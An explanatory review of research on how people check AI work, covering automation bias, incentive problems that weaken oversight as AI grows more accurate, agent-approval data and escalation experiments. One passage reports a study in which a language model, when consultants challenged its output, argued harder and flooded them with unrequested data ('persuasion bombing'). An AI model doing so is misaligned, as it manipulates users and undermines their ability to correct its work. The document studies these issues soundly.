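In most work, the hard part is finding the error, but here the list of right and wrong answers made it easy to see. A teacher who kept the 5 declined to overrule a score that the page contradicted. The experiment therefore measures willingness to correct errors rather than ability to find them, so its title, about why experts "miss" AI's errors, is slightly misleading. The task is still a good test of automation bias as Jovchevski and colleagues define it, because the evidence against the score was in plain view.

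Each teacher marked only one exercise, so none could learn over a term that the AI grader was too strict. They had no deadline, and no real student was waiting for the result. Time pressure might make teachers rely more on a given score, while an ambiguous essay might make them trust their own judgment more. All the teachers worked in Greece, and they were older and better educated than Greek teachers in general. The manager with the budget memo has to find the wrong figure before she can correct it, and her board meets on Thursday.

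### The same test result from an AI

Physicians in Denmark relied less on a diagnostic result when they were told it came from AI instead of a routine test. Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich (2026), in *AI Adoption by Human Experts*, gave 372 primary care physicians six descriptions of patients who might have a urinary tract infection. For each patient, the physicians estimated the probability of an infection and decided whether to prescribe antibiotics. They then saw a positive or negative result and answered again. About half were told that the result came from an AI tool that analyzed patient records, and the rest that it came from a urine dipstick, a strip test.

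The stated accuracy was identical. Both sources had a sensitivity of 80%, meaning that they give a positive result for 80% of infected patients, and a specificity of 60%, meaning that they give a negative result for 60% of uninfected ones. From these numbers, one can work out how far a result should move a physician's estimate:

odds after the result = odds before × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is 0.80/0.40 = 2 for a positive result and 0.20/0.60 = 1/3 for a negative one. A physician who starts at a probability of 50% should therefore move to 67% after a positive result and 25% after a negative one, whether the result came from the AI or the strip.

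Physicians moved their estimates by an average of 18.5 percentage points after a dipstick result and by 7.6 points (41%) less after an AI result. Much of the difference came from physicians who barely used the AI. About 34% of the physicians who saw AI results moved their estimates by less than three points in most of their cases, compared with 7% of those who saw dipstick results.

The physicians who did use the AI responded to its positive results about as strongly as others did to a positive dipstick. They gave too little weight to its negative results, although these were the more informative ones. Danish physicians learn in training that a negative dipstick is good for ruling out an infection, but they had no such rule for the AI. Physicians were also 15 percentage points less likely to drop a planned prescription after a negative result from the AI than after a negative dipstick.

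This discount is not clearly algorithm aversion. The physicians had years of experience with dipsticks, but their only evidence that the AI tool was accurate was a statement in the survey. Some caution toward a new instrument is reasonable, and they might have been just as cautious about a new strip test with an unfamiliar name. Huang and colleagues checked whether the physicians thought more highly of dipsticks than the stated figures warranted, but the discount was about as large among those who had guessed that dipsticks were less accurate than those figures.

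The contrast with Greece is smaller than it looks. The dipstick is a familiar test, not a colleague, so the Danish experiment can't show whether physicians would follow an AI more or less than another doctor's opinion. The physicians also committed to their own estimate before they saw the result, whereas the teachers saw the 5 before they gave a mark. The advice in Greece was wrong, so ignoring it was right, but discounting everything an AI wrote would lead to poor results on the Danish task.

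### Labels on computer code

Programmers routinely review each other's code, so code review is a convenient place to repeat the labeling experiment with a human author for comparison. In *The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions*, Singh, Sovrano and colleagues (2026) asked 385 people to accept or reject a suggested code revision. Some revisions were correct and others were wrong, and the label named either a human or an AI as the source. The label had no statistically supported effect on how often people accepted wrong revisions or rejected correct ones. People accepted more wrong revisions when the code was harder to follow.

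But with roughly 190 people per label, the experiment had at best about an even chance of finding a significant effect if the true difference was ten percentage points. The Greek example showed a difference of that size, assuming teachers either fixed a score or left it unchanged. The experiment makes a large label effect on code unlikely, but not a ten-point effect.

A bigger experiment at Microsoft came closer to ruling an effect out, though it tested a milder label. In *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases*, Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues (2026) had 447 of the company's engineers review the same four pieces of code, three of which contained planted bugs. A note said whether the author, always a person, had used AI. Disclosing AI use made no detectable difference to the ratings of the code or its author, or to the number of comments. Nearly all the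 engineers (97.8%) used AI to write code themselves, so they had little reason to find the note remarkable. However, the study counted comments rather than bugs found, and a reviewer can leave several comments and still miss the bug.

The same engineers did respond to the author's rank, rating code as lower in quality, less readable and less secure when it was attributed to a junior engineer rather than a principal engineer, who is several ranks higher. A comparison between AI and "a colleague" therefore depends on the colleague's rank. The Greek teachers compared an AI with a fellow teacher, while the finance manager would compare it with someone junior to her, whose work she may already judge more critically.

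People can spend longer looking at code when it is labeled as AI-generated. Khojah, de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026), in *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, tracked the eyes of 32 software practitioners as they reviewed human-written code, some of which was labeled as AI-generated. Participants looked at the labeled passages for longer, by up to 60% for more complex code, but the length of their eye movements, which indicates how thoroughly someone reads, stayed about the same. The label also showed the instruction supposedly given to the AI, and 14 participants used it in their review, which may explain some of the extra time. Khojah and colleagues did not measure whether anyone found more errors, so the extra time is not evidence that people correct more.

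Programmers say they hold AI to a stricter standard. In *Plausible Is Not Enough*, a survey of 239 practitioners by Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), 61.1% said they required more evidence before approving an AI-authored change than a human-authored one, and 43.9% said they would block an AI's change while they still had doubts, compared with 19.4% for a person's. The differences were smaller, if there were any, in the experiments where programmers saw the same code under different labels. This may be partly because the survey asked about real AI changes, which can be longer or stranger than a colleague's. People may also overestimate how strict they are.

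Rahman and colleagues describe the experimental evidence on labels as mixed. They cite a 2020 study by Yu Huang and colleagues in which 37 students accepted pull requests slightly less often when the label named a machine as the author. This result points toward stricter treatment of machines, but the machine was an automated repair tool that predates today's AI systems.

The null results are compatible with the Greek one. Wiles and colleagues' experiment with managers also found no average effect of the label on error-catching, but an average can hide effects that depend on the kind of error. If Goulas and colleagues had pooled their harsh and lenient scores, the estimated effect of the AI label would have been about 0.1 points, a third of what they found for harsh scores alone. Budget errors also have a direction, and a manager might leave an AI's pessimistic cost forecast uncorrected because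 it seems prudent, but correct an optimistic one whoever wrote it. Goulas and colleagues' result makes this worth testing, though people may well treat errors in marks and budgets differently.

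## How closely people check AI work, and why checking weakens

Unlike the Greek teachers, the finance manager has to search for the error. As AI systems make fewer errors, reviewers like her have less reason to look for the ones that remain.

### When a check is worth the time

On average, a check saves time when

chance of an error × chance of catching it × time lost if it gets out > time the check takes

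With Lijo's figures, a 15-minute check finds an error about 95% of the time if there is one, and finding it saves 590 minutes. If one draft in five is wrong, the check saves an average of 0.20 × 0.95 × 590 = 112 minutes, far more than the 15 it takes. If one draft in a hundred is wrong, it saves only about six minutes, so the manager would do better to sign without checking. The check breaks even when about 2.7% of drafts are wrong.

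If the manager follows this rule, a more accurate AI can put more wrong memos before the board:

| Drafts with an error | Average saving from a 15-minute check | Does she check? | Wrong memos that reach the board |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 112 minutes | Yes | 1 in 100 |
| 2.5% | 14 minutes | No | 2.5 in 100 |
| 1% | 6 minutes | No | 1 in 100 |

The AI in the middle row makes an eighth as many errors as the one in the top row, but more than twice as many of its errors reach the board. If the figures are right, the middle row is still better than the top one, because checking, repairs and escaped errors together take up about 23 minutes per memo in the top row, 15 in the middle and six in the bottom.

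The manager could shorten the check instead of dropping it. Lijo's formula gives a check of about 16 minutes when 20% of drafts are wrong and less than one minute when 1% are. About 0.85% of memos go out with an error in both cases, so the better AI saves her about 15 minutes per memo but doesn't make the memos the board receives more reliable.

*The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) argues that workers' misjudgments of an AI's ability affect how much effort they make, and therefore whether a better AI improves joint results. By the rule above, people who underestimate an adviser's reliability, as Skitka's and Rieger's participants did, should check more than the true error rate justifies.

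### Recruiters with better and worse AI

In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua (2022) tested whether people put in less effort when they have a better AI. He hired 181 professional recruiters to review 44 résumés each for a software engineering job and decide whom to interview based only on mathematical ability. He built the résumés from an international survey that measured people's numeracy, so he knew the right answers.

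Some recruiters worked alone. The others received recommendations from one of three AIs, which were correct about 75%, 85% or more than 99% of the time, and they knew which one they had. The recruiters practiced on 12 résumés with feedback, and the remaining 32 counted toward a bonus of up to $20. The table shows averages for those 32, adjusted for differences between the recruiters.

| Help | Correct decisions | Seconds per résumé |
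|---|---|---|
| None | 72% | 20 |
| AI that is right 75% of the time | 75% | 30 |
| AI that is right 85% of the time | 74% | 19 |
| AI that is right more than 99% of the time | 85% | 19 |

Recruiters with the weaker AI spent about 11 seconds longer on each résumé than those with the 85% AI, and they followed their AI's recommendations less often. But they did not click through significantly more of the résumé, so they may have spent the extra time thinking about the same information.

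The effect on decisions is much less certain. The weaker AI's one-point advantage could easily be chance (p ≈ 0.5). On a ten-point scale that also took recruiters' confidence into account, those with the weaker AI scored about 0.2 points higher, a borderline result. The HBS AI Institute's *Is AI Making Your Team Lazy?* calls the results "clear and striking", which is fair for time spent but not for decision quality.

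Collins, in *Human-AI collaboration*, makes a more basic objection. Recruiters whose AI was right 85% of the time could have matched that rate by following every recommendation, but they were right 74% of the time. They must therefore have overruled about 11 more right recommendations than wrong ones per 100 résumés. Although they did hurry, following every recommendation would have been both faster and more accurate.

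Dell'Acqua's theoretical model helps explain this. In the model, a person who makes an effort always finds the right answer, so any reason to slack off threatens accuracy. But recruiters working alone were right only 72% of the time. The argument for keeping people alert is stronger when a careful person can reliably find the error, as the manager can with the ledger in front of her.

### The price of staying alert

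The rule for checking counts everyone's time, but the manager may lose only a small part of the time an error wastes. Suppose a wrong memo wastes 60 minutes of her time and 540 minutes of other people's. If she catches the error, she spends ten minutes fixing it, for a net saving of 50 minutes. Even if one draft in five is wrong, a 15-minute check saves her less than ten minutes on average, so she has no selfish reason to do it.

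Her employer could offer a bonus for every memo that turns out to be right. When one draft in five is wrong, checking raises her chance of the bonus by 19 percentage points. If the bonus is her only reason to check, it has to be worth at least 79 minutes of her time (15 minutes/0.19). When one draft in a hundred is wrong, checking raises her chance by less than one point, so the bonus has to be worth about 26 hours, even though she would collect it for 99 memos out of 100 without checking.

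The Wharton professors Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon call this the human-AI contracting paradox. According to Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, they argue that a firm may rationally delay adopting a better AI, rely on it entirely and accept occasional failures, or choose a less reliable one that keeps people engaged. The firm might do any of these even when a person and an AI working together would produce the best results.

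Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, prove a more general version. If a firm pays a fixed amount for each correct output, the expected payment needed to sustain a given effort grows at least in proportion to 1/p, where p is the AI's error rate. Halving the error rate at least doubles the minimum payment in their formula. More elaborate schemes may slow this rise, but the payment still grows without limit as p approaches zero. Random spot checks of the final work do not solve the problem, because the work is nearly always correct whether or not the reviewer looked at it. Yin and colleagues propose rewarding people for catching errors that the firm has planted, since the firm controls how common those are.

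These are theoretical results about people who weigh pay against effort, and the firm in Yin and colleagues' model can't fine anyone. A real manager may also check because she takes pride in her work or fears losing her job. Knowledge at Wharton argues that professional norms are not enough when an AI rarely fails, but it bases this on the theory rather than on measurements. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* mentions more direct evidence, a March 2026 paper on service workers. They failed to check AI-generated content mainly because nobody was paying attention to the errors, and an employer who doesn't notice errors can't reward people for catching them.

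The incentive problem may also change which jobs firms offer. In Fahn, Li and Sun's model (*Toward a Bad Job Economy*, 2026), AI makes satisfactory work much easier to produce, so firms must pay more to get anything better. Some firms then replace well-paid, high-effort jobs with badly paid, low-effort ones, even when the well-paid jobs would create more value overall.

Staying alert takes less effort when people know where an AI tends to fail. Suppose nearly all of the AI's errors involve multi-year contracts and the budget memo contains one such contract. Even if only one draft in a hundred is wrong, checking that line is worthwhile because it takes five minutes and saves almost six on average. In Wharton Human AI Research's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better*, Cachon describes knowing when to let AI take a task and when to step in as a separate skill from reviewing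 or fixing the output.

### Why rare errors are easier to miss

So far, we have assumed that the chance of catching an error stays at 95% however rare errors are, which is probably too optimistic. Psychologists have found that people who search images for rare targets, such as weapons in luggage X-rays, miss a larger share of them than people who search for common ones. Searchers who seldom find anything tend to stop sooner and to want stronger evidence before they report a target.

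If the same happens with documents, a better AI weakens review in two ways: the manager has less reason to check, and she catches a smaller share of the errors when she does. If her 15-minute check found only 70% of errors when one draft in a hundred was wrong, it would save about four minutes instead of six. But looking for a shape in an image differs from checking a figure against a ledger, so the effect may not be the same size for memos.

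A short run of good work may not be enough to make people check less carefully. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 people check figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from companies' tables of greenhouse gas emissions. The first three figures were all correct for half of the people and all wrong for the rest. This made no meaningful difference to how well they checked the next seven. But three figures is a very short run compared with the months of correct memos a manager might see from a good system.

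### When reporting an error takes extra work

Beck and colleagues mainly wanted to know what makes people accept wrong figures. Each participant saw ten tables, each with a figure to mark as correct or incorrect. The researchers wrote the figures themselves, imitating errors a real AI had made. Four of the last seven figures were wrong.

Half of the participants only had to mark wrong figures, while the other half also had to correct them. Those who had to make corrections flagged fewer figures and accepted more wrong ones. This fits the researchers' expectation that people avoid answers that create more work for them.

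However, the extra step did not reduce overall accuracy. People who had to enter the right figure also rejected fewer correct ones, and judged 68% of the figures correctly, compared with 66% in the other group. The researchers found no difference in accuracy after adjusting for participants' characteristics. Perhaps people kept their doubts to themselves unless they could find a better figure. That would prevent some false alarms but also hide doubts that a second reviewer could have followed up.

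The type of error mattered far more than the extra step. Participants caught 82% of wrong digits and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% of errors that required understanding the rules for what counts as a company's emissions. The license error in the budget memo is like these if the AI counted a three-year contract as one year's cost. The $1.2 million appears in the accounts, so the manager can see that it is wrong only if she knows how to treat the contract.

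Participants spent about 55 seconds on a table whether the figure was right or wrong, so the errors did not seem to slow them down. A bonus of £0.75 for the most accurate tenth of participants also had no meaningful effect. This is weak evidence for or against the contracting paradox, because the bonus was small and most of the figures were wrong.

About 1,200 of the participants had answered questions about AI and automation a week earlier. The more skeptical half caught more errors and were more accurate overall, and attitude predicted performance better than age, sex or ethnicity did. *Bias in the Loop* concludes in its published abstract that good results depend partly on who does the reviewing. This is compatible with the deference of the skeptical Greek teachers, because skeptics can be more careful than enthusiasts even if both defer to AI more than they would to a colleague.

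Skeptics also rejected more correct figures. That did little harm here because four of the seven figures were wrong. If one figure in a hundred were wrong, most of the figures they rejected would be correct. An office that chose its most suspicious people as reviewers might catch more errors but also send back a lot of good work.

### Giving good advice too little weight

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) found that 227 professional radiologists did not gain from the help of an AI that was better than they were. This suggests that they did not simply trust the AI too much, since they would then have gained from its better estimates. The radiologists estimated the probability of abnormalities in chest X-rays, sometimes with the AI's estimate and sometimes without. The researchers judged the estimates against the combined opinion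 of five experienced specialists.

The AI alone was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. When radiologists saw the AI's estimates, they moved their own closer to them, reducing the average gap by about 18%, and took about 4% longer. Their accuracy did not improve on average. It did improve when they had access to the patient's clinical history, so they could use new information when it came in a familiar form.

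To find out why, the researchers compared each radiologist's estimates for the same patient with and without the AI. The model that fitted best was roughly

log odds with AI = 0.26 × AI's evidence + 0.88 × own log odds

Odds are the probability that a patient has the condition divided by the probability that the patient does not, and log odds are the logarithm of the odds. A person who combined the two sources correctly would give each a weight of 1. Suppose a radiologist thinks there is a 50% chance of disease, and the AI provides new evidence that is nine times as likely in a sick patient as in a healthy one. The radiologist's estimate should rise to 90%, but if the AI's evidence gets a weight of 0.26, it rises to only about 64%. The Danish physicians in Huang and colleagues' study also changed their estimates too little after an AI result.

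Giving the AI's estimate too little weight would not by itself cancel the whole benefit, since even a small adjustment in the right direction helps. But the radiologists also mistakenly treated the AI's estimate as independent of their own, although both came largely from the same X-ray. If a radiologist raises her estimate because of a faint shadow, the AI may raise its estimate because of the same shadow, and she then counts it twice. When the AI put the probability of disease between 20% and 60%, radiologists tended to raise their own estimates, whereas combining the two estimates correctly would have lowered them.

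The advice therefore helped when the AI was confident that there was no abnormality and hurt when the AI was uncertain, and the two effects roughly canceled out. It also helped radiologists who were unsure and hurt those who were confident there was no abnormality. The researchers conclude that most cases should go to either a radiologist or the AI alone, and few to a radiologist who can see the AI's estimate.

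The AI dates from 2019, and it gave the radiologists a probability for each condition instead of a finished report. Today's systems are more accurate, so ignoring them does more harm. It isn't known whether people double-count a written report in the same way, but the manager could do so with the budget. If she and the AI both rely on an outdated price list, their agreement is almost no evidence that the price is right.

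### How people can trust AI too little and too much

The same person can easily underuse good advice and accept bad output. Suppose an AI gets 90 of 100 figures right, and a manager rejects 20 without being able to tell which are wrong. On average, she rejects 18 of the 90 correct figures and accepts eight of the ten wrong ones.

If she became more trusting, she would reject fewer correct figures but accept more wrong ones, and becoming less trusting would do the reverse. Neither change would help her tell correct figures from wrong ones. Dell'Acqua's recruiters had this problem with the 85% AI, since their corrections did more harm than good. BCG, the consulting firm, found something similar in a 2023 experiment with generative AI. When the AI suited the task, people could make its output worse by trying to improve it, and when it didn't, its persuasive output made the mismatch hard to spot.

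It therefore matters at which point people fail to tell right output from wrong. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026), a review of research on plausible but false AI answers, distinguishes three responses. Skepticism means recognizing that an answer may be wrong or may need checking. Verification means comparing the answer with another source, which people may try and fail to do. Reliance means letting the answer affect a decision.

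The manager's check fails if she looks up the license contract, sees $1.2 million, misses that it covers three years, and signs with more confidence than she had before checking. A warning that AI makes mistakes would not help her, because she is already skeptical enough to look.

Most research doesn't measure skepticism, verification and reliance separately. All 18 studies that Blanchard and colleagues classify examine reliance, but only six examine verification and two examine skepticism. Researchers often infer from lower reliance on a wrong answer that people doubted or checked it.

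Liu and colleagues observed 77 participants using an AI that gave some plausible but false information. According to Blanchard and colleagues, those who relied on it too much often copied whole paragraphs and didn't read the task properly. Some also hesitated over false information but then accepted it.

### When checking makes people surer of a wrong answer

Even people with plenty of time to check may not catch an AI's errors. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) paid 106 freelancers to answer 48 difficult two-choice questions about law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. Participants saw an answer from an AI they knew was usually but not always right, then researched the question online for about 20 minutes.

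The research made them more confident in the AI's answer even when it was wrong, although their confidence rose more when it was right. After about 16 hours of research each, they got 73–74% of the questions right. The AI got 75% right, so they would have done about as well by accepting all of its answers. Ten people who did the same research without seeing the AI's answers also got 73% right.

One explanation, suggested by the title, is that people look for evidence that supports what they already believe. A long answer also contains many true details, and confirming them may make the whole answer seem sounder. But the questions were far outside most participants' expertise, so some may have misunderstood what they found. The AI was a 2023 version of GPT-4. A newer model would probably make fewer errors on these questions, but those errors might be harder for a non-expert to find.

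Reviewers can also question the AI itself. In another experiment by Recchia and colleagues, 192 people discussed similar questions with an AI and could not consult other sources. Their accuracy rose from about 56% to 71%, still below the AI's own 75%. The researchers examined 72 cases in which a participant had reached the right answer although the AI's initial answer was wrong. In 40 of them, the participant had drawn out contradictions or pieced together the right answer by asking in different ways. Questioning can work, but it depends on the AI contradicting itself, so it does not help reviewers notice a mistake that the AI repeats consistently.

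An AI may also argue back when people check its work. *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks* (Stackpole, 2026) describes a study of 244 BCG consultants who used a language model for business analysis. When they challenged its output, the model argued harder for it instead of reconsidering it. *Validating LLM Output?* (MIT Sloan Management Review) adds that the model appealed to logic, trust and emotion, and gave the consultants large amounts of data and analysis they hadn't asked for. The researchers call this "persuasion bombing".

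The study shows a problem with asking a model to confirm its own output. A manager who asks the AI whether $1.2 million is right may get three paragraphs of reasons why it is. If she reads the dates in the contract instead, she can check the figure without being swayed by the AI's arguments. Hila Lifshitz, one of the researchers, told MIT Sloan that "the entire human-in-the-loop architecture is compromised," which goes too far if it means that people can't usefully review AI work at all.

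### Approving and interrupting AI agents

Usage data can show whether people check less as they get used to an AI system. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) analyzed how people use Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for writing and running software. By default, users have to approve each action, but they can let the agent act without approval.

New users let Claude Code run without approving its actions in about 20% of sessions. Blockchain News reports that the share was over 40% among people who had used it for about 750 sessions. But experienced users interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (single stretches of work by the agent), compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this to mean that people gradually stop reviewing each action and step in when they see a need.

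Experienced users are still paying attention, since they would not interrupt more if they had stopped. But the higher rate of interruptions doesn't prove that they check more closely. A user who approves each action can stop the agent by refusing the next one, while a user who lets it run has to interrupt, so some of the increase may come from users switching from approving actions to letting the agent run. Refusing an action also prevents a mistake, whereas an interruption may come after the agent has made one.

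Anthropic notes that some users may have wanted to give the agent more independence from the start but needed time to find the setting. People who reach 750 sessions may also differ from beginners in their skills and projects. The figures measure how often people intervened, not how many errors they caught or missed.

Figures for Anthropic's own staff fit the rule for checking better. *Anthropic Analyzed Millions of Claude Code Sessions* (gu-log, 2026) reports that between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled and the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Users may have stepped in less often because the agent made fewer mistakes, or because they had started to overlook them. Only a separate count of missed errors could distinguish these explanations.

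## Checking the work oneself or passing it up

A manager who doubts a license figure in a memo but has no time to check the ledger can ask the chief financial officer to look at it. Anthropic's usage data show when people stop an AI agent, but not when they ask someone else to check its work. Researchers can study that choice only by giving reviewers the option to escalate and counting how many do.

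### Three authors for the same documents

Wiles and colleagues did this with managers in human resources and finance. They first surveyed 1,261 managers, directors and executives. Of these, 31% said their leaders described AI as a teammate or employee, and 23% said their company listed AI agents on its organization chart or a similar chart of who does which work.

About a week later, 857 of them returned for the experiment, and the researchers analyzed the 813 who passed an attention check. Each manager had five documents with planted errors and 20 minutes to review as many as possible. Finance managers got budget documents, and human resources managers got job descriptions.

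Each manager read one of three accounts of where the documents came from. Some read that they had drafted the documents with an AI tool they had recently started using. Others read that the author was ALEX-3, an "AI employee" that had joined their team six months earlier and appeared on the organization chart as reporting to them. The rest read a similar account in which the author was Alex, a human employee.

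The first two accounts differ in more than the word "employee". The tool is new and the manager used it herself, while ALEX-3 has worked for her for six months, which might be a reason to check its work less. The human Alex has been there as long as ALEX-3, so comparing those two avoids the problem.

The experiment ran in January 2026, according to its public registration, *AI Framing and Review Behavior* (Bedard, 2026). The detailed results below come from a preliminary draft dated March. HCAMag's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee* describes a July version with a new subtitle and the same main result.

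### No difference on average

Across all the managers, the label had no significant effect on how well they caught errors or how often they escalated. Those who thought an AI tool had written the documents caught about 41% of the errors, and about 70% of their flags were right. Their average F1 was 0.48, and the average was 0.003 lower with the AI employee label and 0.001 lower with the human label. The 95% confidence interval for the AI employee label's effect on F1 runs from about -0.04 to 0.03, so a large average effect is unlikely.

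The effect might have been larger if everyone had taken in the label. Afterward, only 76% of managers in the AI tool group could say who had drafted the documents, compared with about 89% in the AI employee group. In an office, a manager would know whether a memo came from a colleague or a piece of software.

Wiles and colleagues asked about escalation twice, after the timed review. The first question was simply whether the manager wanted someone else to review the documents as well. This cost nothing, and nearly everyone said yes. The second version had stakes, in the form of reward tickets:

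| Decision | Manager caught fewer than half of the errors | Manager caught more than half |
|---|---|---|
| Asks for another review | Gains 3 tickets | Loses 3 tickets |
| Does not ask | No change | No change |

If p is the chance that she caught fewer than half, asking for another review earns her an average of 3p − 3(1 − p) = 6p − 3 tickets, which is positive only when p is above 50%. The rule therefore rewards managers for recognizing a poor review and penalizes them for wasting a colleague's time after a good one.

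Among managers in the AI tool group whose companies don't list AI agents on their charts, the share who escalated fell from 98% to 45% with these stakes. For the whole AI tool group, it fell from 97% to 46%. The AI employee label raised the share who escalated with these stakes by two percentage points and the human label lowered it by one, but either difference could easily be chance.

The 46% looks low. Managers caught 41% of the errors on average, so most of them probably caught fewer than half and would have gained tickets by escalating. Perhaps they overestimated how many errors they had caught. People who do this will escalate too rarely, whoever wrote the work.

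Managers distinguished between human and AI drafters when they answered questions about policy. About 42% of those in the AI tool group would give such an assistant at least some authority to decide without human intervention. The share was 23 points higher for a human assistant and about 6 points higher for an AI employee, though the 6-point difference could be chance. Managers were also more willing to coach the human, but they caught no more and no fewer of the human's errors.

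### Managers whose companies list AI agents

The label seemed to matter for the managers whose companies already had AI agents on their charts. The table shows the estimates for this subgroup.

| Outcome | AI tool label | Change with AI employee label | Change with human employee label |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | 0.44 | −0.07 | +0.05 |
| Escalated when it had stakes | 50% | +22 points | −14 points |
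| Share of accountability given to themselves | 51% | −9 points | +6 points |

For the last row, managers divided 100 points of accountability for the documents among themselves, their team, the AI system and their organization's leaders. They gave the AI system about 8 points more when it was labeled an AI employee. Wiles and colleagues call this an accountability wedge because an AI system can't lose its job or be sued, so people still have to answer for its mistakes.

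The researchers suggest that the phrase "AI employee" is meaningless in most companies but not in those that give such agents an official role. Emma Wiles, who led the study, told HCAMag that people might eventually blame a spreadsheet for an error if everyone called it Steve. Managers at companies where the agents have an official role were also more likely to say that they review AI content more thoroughly (66% against 59% elsewhere), so their own reports of checking would not have predicted the result.

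These estimates come from small groups. The three labels were shown to 261, 278 and 274 managers. If 23% of each group worked at companies with AI agents on their charts, the subgroup had only about 60 to 64 managers per label. About one manager in eight had no F1 score, which leaves roughly 55 per label for that measure.

The published standard errors give a 95% confidence interval of almost zero to about 0.13 for the fall in F1, and of about 8 to 36 points for the rise in escalation. The evidence that these managers escalated more is therefore stronger than the evidence that they caught less.

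The estimates also depend on managers who saw the human employee label, because the statistical model pools the AI tool and human employee groups to work out how managers at these companies differ from others. The model's coefficients imply that a direct comparison of the AI tool and AI employee labels within the subgroup would show F1 falling by roughly 0.05 and escalation rising by roughly 19 points. The accountability that managers gave themselves would fall by about 5 points instead of 9.

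Wiles and colleagues report a further test against the human label, but it is not independent confirmation because it uses the same model with a different baseline and gives identical estimates for the effect of the charts.

When researchers find no overall effect, they can often find one in some subgroup by chance. Here, F1 rose by 0.015 among the other 77% of managers, which almost exactly offset the fall in the subgroup. The public part of the registration doesn't mention a split by organization charts, and the full analysis plan isn't public, so outsiders can't tell whether the researchers chose the split in advance. They did check daily AI use, working in technology and company size, and none produced the same pattern.

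Those checks don't account for seniority. In companies with AI agents on their charts, 43% of respondents were managers below director level, compared with 30% elsewhere. Less senior people may be quicker to ask for a second opinion, though that alone wouldn't explain why they did so more for ALEX-3 than for Alex. The subgroup result is weak evidence for a general rule about AI employees, but it is a good reason to run a larger experiment in such companies.

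### The 16% and 18% figures

BCG's *Why You Shouldn't Treat AI Agents Like Employees*, a summary of a Harvard Business Review article, gives the drop in errors caught as 18%, while the draft gives 16%. The two figures probably refer to different measures. F1 fell 16% (by 0.069 from 0.44), while recall, the share of errors that managers caught, fell 19% (by 0.071 from 0.37). "Identified 18% fewer errors" describes recall, so the 18% may come from a slightly different version of the recall calculation.

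The experiment behind this figure had 813 usable participants, and the drop appeared only in the subgroup, about 120 of whom saw one of the two AI labels. BCG presents the figure as a finding from more than 1,200 managers, which is the size of the survey.

Several other accounts leave out both the null result and the subgroup. They include a summary by Kropp, Bedard and colleagues, four of whom worked on the study, and a Fortune article by Rogelberg (2026), *Adding AI ‘employees’ is backfiring by creating new office scapegoats*. Readers of either would think that calling an AI system an employee made managers in general less careful.

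In the March draft, the AI employee label had no significant effect on how much people worried about losing their jobs, although Rogelberg also reports that those who saw the label worried more. The link appeared in the earlier survey, where managers whose leaders described AI as a teammate were more worried about their jobs. That is a correlation, and companies that describe AI this way may also be planning to automate more.

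Other journalists described the result correctly. The Star's *We're only starting to grasp the pitfalls of using AI at work* (2026), reprinted from The New York Times, first reports that the source of the documents generally made little difference, then turns to the subgroup. Krass does the same for MIT in *Adding AI to the Org Chart?*.

### Passing the buck or recognizing a poor review

Matthew Kropp of BCG, one of the researchers, told Rogelberg that managers who escalated an AI employee's work were "passing the buck" and creating work for others. Wiles gave HCAMag a similar interpretation, that managers feel checking an AI employee is already someone else's job.

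But managers who caught fewer errors had more reason to escalate, because the payment rule rewarded them for escalating. A manager who skims the budget memo, realizes it and asks for a second review is doing what her employer should want at that point, even if a careful review would have been better.

The researchers asked about escalation only after the managers had finished reviewing. Unless the managers expected the question, they can't have checked less because they planned to pass the documents on. They may still have felt less responsible from the start, but even then they asked for help only after the weak review.

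Wiles and colleagues measure "escalation decision alignment", which is 1 if a manager escalates after a poor review or declines to escalate after a good one, and 0 otherwise. Among managers at companies with AI agents on their org charts, alignment calculated from the published coefficients was about 51% when the AI was labeled a tool and about 68% when it was labeled an employee. By the experiment's own standard, the managers said to be avoiding responsibility made better decisions about when to escalate.

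This could be sound judgment, but indiscriminate escalation would have a similar effect. Suppose eight in ten managers caught fewer than half of the errors. If each of them decides by tossing a coin, half will escalate and half of the decisions will be right. If 72% now escalate, still at random, 63% of the decisions will be right:

0.72 × 0.80 + 0.28 × 0.20 ≈ 0.63

Most of the improvement in alignment could therefore come from managers escalating more often without judging their own performance any more accurately. A second version of the measure, based on managers' assessments of their own performance, hardly changed. The draft's results don't show whether managers were avoiding responsibility or using good judgment.

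For the company, the more useful question is how many errors remain after the second review. Suppose that the second reviewer catches 37% of whatever errors are left, as the managers in the subgroup did with the AI tool label, and that escalation has nothing to do with how well the first review went. With the AI tool label, the first review catches 37% of the errors and half of the documents go on to a second reviewer:

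0.37 + 0.50 × 0.63 × 0.37 ≈ 0.49

With the AI employee label, the first review catches only 30%, but 72% of the documents go on:

0.30 + 0.72 × 0.70 × 0.37 ≈ 0.49

If the second reviewer does a full check, the extra escalation would almost exactly make up for the weaker first review, and would add 22 second reviews for every 100 documents. Kropp would then be right about the extra work, but the documents would be no worse.

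### When two reviewers catch less than one

If one reviewer catches 70% of errors and a second, equally good reviewer works independently, the second should catch 70% of the 30% that the first one missed. Together they catch

1 − 0.30 × 0.30 = 0.91

or 91%. Cymek (2024), in *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, uses this example to show why airports and hospitals have two people do the same check. A third reviewer would raise the figure to 97.3%.

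The second review is worth less if each person relaxes because the other is there. If both catch only 50%, they catch 75% together, which is barely better than one person working alone at 70%. The break-even point comes when

1 − (1 − q)² = 0.70

which gives q ≈ 0.45. If sharing the task cuts each reviewer's rate from 70% to below about 45%, two people catch fewer errors than one, and they take up two people's time.

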